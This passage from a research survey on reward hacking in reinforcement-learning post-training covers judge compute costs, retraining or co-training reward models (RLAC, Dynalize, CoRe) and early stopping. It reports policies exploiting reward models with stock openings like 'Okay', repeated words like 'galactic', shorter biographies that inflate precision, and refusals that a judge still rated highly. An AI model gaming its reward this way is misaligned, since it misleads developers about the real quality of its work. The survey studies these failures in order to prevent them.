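Compute used for the judge can't be used to generate the policy's answers or train on them. Suppose the policy and the judge each have 8 billion parameters, and the policy writes answers of 1,000 tokens. Generating one answer takes about 16 trillion operations, and training on it takes about 48 trillion. A judge that reads the answer and generates 1,000 tokens of reasoning uses another 32 trillion, a third of the total. Its share rises to 73% with 10,000 tokens of reasoning and 96% with 100,000. At the larger budgets in the table above, judging would therefore use nearly all of a training run's compute.

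Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, studied how best to divide a fixed compute budget among writing answers, updating the policy and computing rewards. They trained Qwen2.5 policies on mathematics with GRPO and counted the operations used for each. For a 3-billion-parameter policy with rewards from simple rules, the highest reward came when updates took about 72% of the compute. With a 7-billion-parameter process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, the best share for updates was about 44%.

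The researchers explain that the process reward model uses part of the budget itself, so the lower share doesn't mean the policy needs less learning. But a stand-in that they say uses little compute led to almost the same share, about 45%, so the compute used for feedback may not fully explain the lower share.

The compute-heavy feedback brought little visible benefit. The best policy trained with the process reward model averaged 71.4% on two mathematics benchmarks, compared with 70.8% for the best policy rewarded only for correct final answers, a difference of about three questions in 500. Stronger feedback might matter more where no program can check the answer. Wilhelm and Kao did not measure reward hacking, and they treat their runs with different amounts of judge compute as exploratory. The best way to divide compute between the judge and policy training to prevent exploitation therefore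 remains unknown.

### Updating the judge during training

A developer can instead change the judge as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues worked out what would happen if a developer collected fresh labels and trained a new reward model k times during a run. They assumed that each new reward model would be as reliable on the current policy's answers as the original was on the first policy's. The gold score would then be

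R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k),

which peaks at k times the original distance. If distance grows in proportion to training steps, ten reward models would let the policy train about ten times as long. In the illustration, achieving the same delay through thinking alone takes 100 times the budget per verdict if a is 1/2. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and they expect it to fail when k is very large.

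One way to keep a judge up to date is to train it against the policy. In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a critic to name one likely flaw in each answer, such as a false date in a biography or an input that will crash a program. An outside check then decides whether the flaw is real. The critic earns a reward if it is, and the policy earns one if it isn't. This trains the critic to find new kinds of mistakes as the policy starts making them, with only one check per answer.

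An 8-billion-parameter policy trained this way reached 88.9% factual precision on eight-sentence biographies. Checking every fact during training gave 86.7% precision and took 5.7 times as many checks.

The researchers also froze the critic to see whether updating it mattered. On programming tasks, the share of the frozen critic's proposed tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the updated critic's share stayed above 39%. The policy trained with the updated critic solved 93.3% of the 164 problems in the HumanEval benchmark, compared with 92.1% for the policy trained with the frozen one. That is a difference of only two problems, so the drop in the frozen critic's share is stronger evidence that updating matters.

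On biographies, a smaller policy trained with the frozen critic had slightly higher precision than one whose critic kept learning, 82.5% against 81.7%. It achieved this by writing less, averaging about 18 correct facts per biography compared with about 22. When Wu and colleagues replaced the outside check with random verdicts, precision fell below that of the untrained policy. The method therefore works only where there is a reliable way to check whether a flaw is real, which many judged tasks lack.

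Retraining a reward model on known exploits may not stop a new policy from hacking it. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) collected the tricks that a counseling policy had learned, such as asking several questions at once. They then retrained the reward model on its original 30,000 pairs plus about 15,000 that favored answers without these tricks. A new policy trained on the retrained model's scores still learned to hack it, mostly with different tricks. Retraining barely changed the reward model's accuracy on its test set, from 78.5% to 78.6%.

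The paper's main method, Dynalize, corrects the reward during training. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's recent answers, looks for recurring flaws that the reward model scores highly, and proposes at most one new penalty. A smaller judge then checks every answer against the current list of penalties, and each violation subtracts half a point from the reward. The large model reads only about one answer in 80, so the developer can afford a very capable one. Reading many answers together also helps it detect patterns that would look harmless in a single answer.

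Without penalties, about 60% of the counseling policy's replies eventually began with "Okay," and almost all of a second policy's stories contained the word "galactic." Dynalize added 20 different penalties during the 200 steps of counseling training, the last at step 187. The policy was still developing new habits near the end of the run, so a list of penalties written at the start would have missed them.

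Updating the judge is also risky if nothing outside the loop corrects it. *CoRe* (2026), which trains video generators, updated the reward model five to ten times for every generator update. The gap between the reward model's scores for generated and real videos stayed near zero, whereas it grew with a fixed reward model. But the reward model supplies both scores, so a stable gap doesn't prove that the videos are good. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a policy and judge that adapt together can settle on a new form of hacking that is harder to see. It concludes that human preference data remains necessary.

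Developers already use judges with fixed criteria. Baldo and colleagues cite the technical reports for DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025), DeepSeek-V4 (2026), Kimi K2 (2025) and Kimi K2.5 (2026) as examples of rubric-based rewards. For DeepSeekMath-V2 (2025), by contrast, DeepSeek retrained the judge between rounds of training.

### Stopping early

The alternative that takes the least compute is to stop training before the policy exploits the judge much. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as early stopping. The penalty made the gold score level off sooner but did not raise the gold score the policy could reach at a given KL divergence.

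Baldo and colleagues' results show how much stopping can save. The table gives scores on outside benchmarks for counseling (scored from 1 to 6) and creative writing (0 to 100).

| Reward | Counseling, peak | Counseling, step 200 | Writing, peak | Writing, step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

At step 200, the penalties had raised scores by 0.43 points in counseling and 5.7 in writing, compared with training on the reward model alone. Using the policy saved at the peak of the reward-model-only run would have achieved nearly three quarters of that gain in both tasks, without an extra judge. The penalties added the rest by letting the policy improve for longer, though its scores still slipped after their peak.

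The same language model proposed the penalties and graded these benchmarks, which could have favored Dynalize. But when two other models graded the counseling conversations, Dynalize's advantage late in training was at least as large.

To stop training at the right time, a developer needs a measure of quality that the policy's exploits don't inflate. The reward model's score didn't work here, because it kept rising after the benchmark scores had begun to fall. A separate gold judge may not work either, since Liu and colleagues' gold judge gave increasingly high scores to the policy that refused to write essays.
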